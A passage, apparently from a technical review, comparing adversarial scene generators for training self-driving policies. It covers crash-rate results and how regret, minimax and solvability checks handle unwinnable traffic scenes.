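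|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic, random | 18.7% ± 2.7 | 40.3% ± 1.5 |
| CAT, random | 16.0% ± 1.3 | 35.8% ± 2.0 |
| Tuned generator, random | 14.8% ± 2.6 | 33.3% ± 1.3 |
| Tuned generator, fixed difficulty measures | 14.7% ± 2.3 | 35.5% ± 4.4 |
| Tuned generator, past results | 14.9% ± 1.1 | 35.0% ± 1.9 |
| Tuned generator, predicted failure | 11.8% ± 1.8 | 31.4% ± 3.5 |

Replacing CAT's scenes with solvable ones lowered the crash rate by 1.2 percentage points in normal traffic, which is within the reported spread, and by 2.5 points in adversarial traffic. Route completion rose by about 2 points in both. These results favour the solvable scenes, but only slightly.

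Sampling scenes by predicted failure produced the larger improvement in normal traffic. Before the drive, a neural network estimates the policy's probability of success, p, and AlignADV weights the scene by 1 − p. The robot navigation results of Rutherford and colleagues suggest that this rule works well only if nearly all scenes are solvable, because unsolvable scenes get the highest weight.

AlignADV needed about 564,000 simulation steps to bring the crash rate in normal traffic below 16%, 40.6% fewer than the 950,000 CAT needed. CAT's final rate was 15.95%, so a slightly different threshold could change this difference considerably.

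### How much harm unwinnable scenes do

Mei and colleagues, citing Feng and colleagues (2026), write that unsolvable scenes can make a policy too conservative or cause training to collapse. Their own results show a milder effect. The policy trained with CAT crashed less in both tests than the one trained on recorded traffic, and it completed more of its route. The benefit of practicing in dangerous traffic outweighed any harm from CAT's unsolvable scenes.

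The harm is much greater when unwinnable levels dominate. Dennis and colleagues trained a simulated hopping robot against an adversary that applied forces to its joints. They raised the limit on these forces from 10% to 100% of the robot's own strength over 300 rounds, then kept it there. Once the limit reached 100%, the minimax adversary held the robot's return at zero, while the task remained solvable with PAIRED.

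If the policy can recognise an unwinnable level, bad habits learned there need not affect its behaviour elsewhere. In Lava World, however, the agent could not see the goal, so it jumped into the lava even when the goal was on the platform. Traffic can create the same problem, because a car about to make an unavoidable cut-in may look like any other car in the next lane. A policy that often meets such cut-ins may learn to brake or swerve whenever a car comes near, which would be consistent with the overcautious student in Zhang and colleagues' work.

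However, overcautious driving does not prove that the training scenes were unwinnable. Zhang and colleagues also used their teacher, trained with all three reward terms, to create training data for two complete driving systems. One had no collisions in the dangerous test scenes, but on recorded motorways it covered only 62% of an expert planner's distance. A version trained directly on the dangerous test scenes covered 61%, even though the expert had driven those scenes without a collision. The other system covered about the same distance as the expert after training on the teacher's scenes, so the effect also depends on how the driving system works.

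### What each safeguard gets wrong

Regret, a reference driver and learnability can each let through unwinnable scenes and reject winnable ones.

| Safeguard | Unwinnable scenes it can admit | Winnable scenes it can reject |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated regret | Crashes that a better or luckier driver would make less severe | Scenes that none of the available drivers has solved |
| Expert or planner check | Scenes that a driver can survive only by knowing the future | Scenes that need a manoeuvre the expert does not use |
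| Learnability | Scenes that a policy wins only by chance | Scenes that the policy has not yet solved |

The expert in AlignADV knows in advance where every other vehicle will go. Suppose a car pulls out and stops 20 metres ahead of the learning car, which is travelling at 20 metres per second. Braking at 8 metres per second squared, the learning car needs 25 metres to stop, so it crashes even if it brakes the moment the other car appears. The expert can start braking a second earlier, 40 metres away, and stop in time. AlignADV would count this scene as solvable if the expert could then complete enough of its route, but an ordinary driver could avoid the crash only by already driving more slowly.

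True regret has the same problem, as in the example of the pedestrian behind the van. A comparison driver that sees only what the learning car sees would make the test fairer, provided it drives well enough.

The expert also can only follow its lane and respond to danger by braking or, if a car is approaching from behind and the road ahead is clear, by accelerating. If the only escape is to swerve into an empty lane, the expert crashes and AlignADV labels the scene unsolvable. The route requirement can also cause mistakes, because an expert that stops safely behind a lorry blocking the road halfway along the route has still failed. The 20 remaining failures are therefore scenes that this expert could not solve, and some may be winnable.

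A mistaken rejection by a fixed expert also lasts longer than one based on the policy's own results. Once the policy first solves a scene, the scene's learnability rises above zero, and a designer that occasionally retests old scenes will detect this. The expert's result on a scene stays the same throughout training. Mei and colleagues suggest using several more advanced experts. If the designer kept every scene that at least one of them survived, it would reject fewer winnable scenes, but it would still accept scenes that require knowledge of the future.

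A designer can also combine the checks, using a reference driver to remove scenes that appear hopeless and the policy's failure rate or learnability to choose which of the others to practise. AlignADV combines an expert with the failure rate. Learnability might be safer than the failure rate if the expert is unreliable, because it gives no weight to scenes on which the policy always fails.

### When a minimax adversary is the better choice

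Minimax has a clear advantage when every level is winnable and the worst result matters most. Suppose a policy earns 10 points on an icy ramp, where the best driver earns 30, and 50 on a dry ramp, where the best driver earns 90. A regret designer chooses the dry ramp because the policy has 40 points to gain there and only 20 on the ice. A minimax adversary chooses the icy ramp, where the policy does worst. Lanier and colleagues make this argument for FARR, noting that regret does not generally select the hardest feasible tasks.

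Limits on the adversary can keep levels winnable without a separate check. If the adversary controls only a single force pushing a robot, a developer can widen the force's permitted range until just before the task becomes impossible. Lanier and colleagues expect this to become impractical when the adversary controls many settings or whole layouts. Merging has this difficulty because its parameters interact.

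A model of realistic traffic can also limit an adversary, and the experiment by Zhang and colleagues shows that this can work well in emergencies. The student trained by their realistic minimax teacher collided in 2.14% of dangerous scenes, compared with 8.78% for the student trained by the regret-like teacher. If the collision rates in the two tests are comparable, the minimax student would collide less often overall once dangerous scenes made up more than about 21% of its driving. Everyday traffic has far fewer emergencies than that, but a developer who wants a policy just for emergencies might still prefer the minimax student.

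Minimax also suits stress tests that measure how severe a crash could be. The policy does not learn during such a test, so an unwinnable scene cannot harm its training. Rempe and colleagues consider unsolvable scenes useless for evaluation as well as for training. That is reasonable if the only question is whether a planner could have avoided a collision, but unavoidable collisions also differ in severity. On the 30-metre ramp from the first section, a car that never brakes hits the barrier at 90 km/h, while one that brakes fully from the start hits it at about 43 km/h. A solvability filter would discard this scene, although the difference in speed could decide whether the passengers survive.
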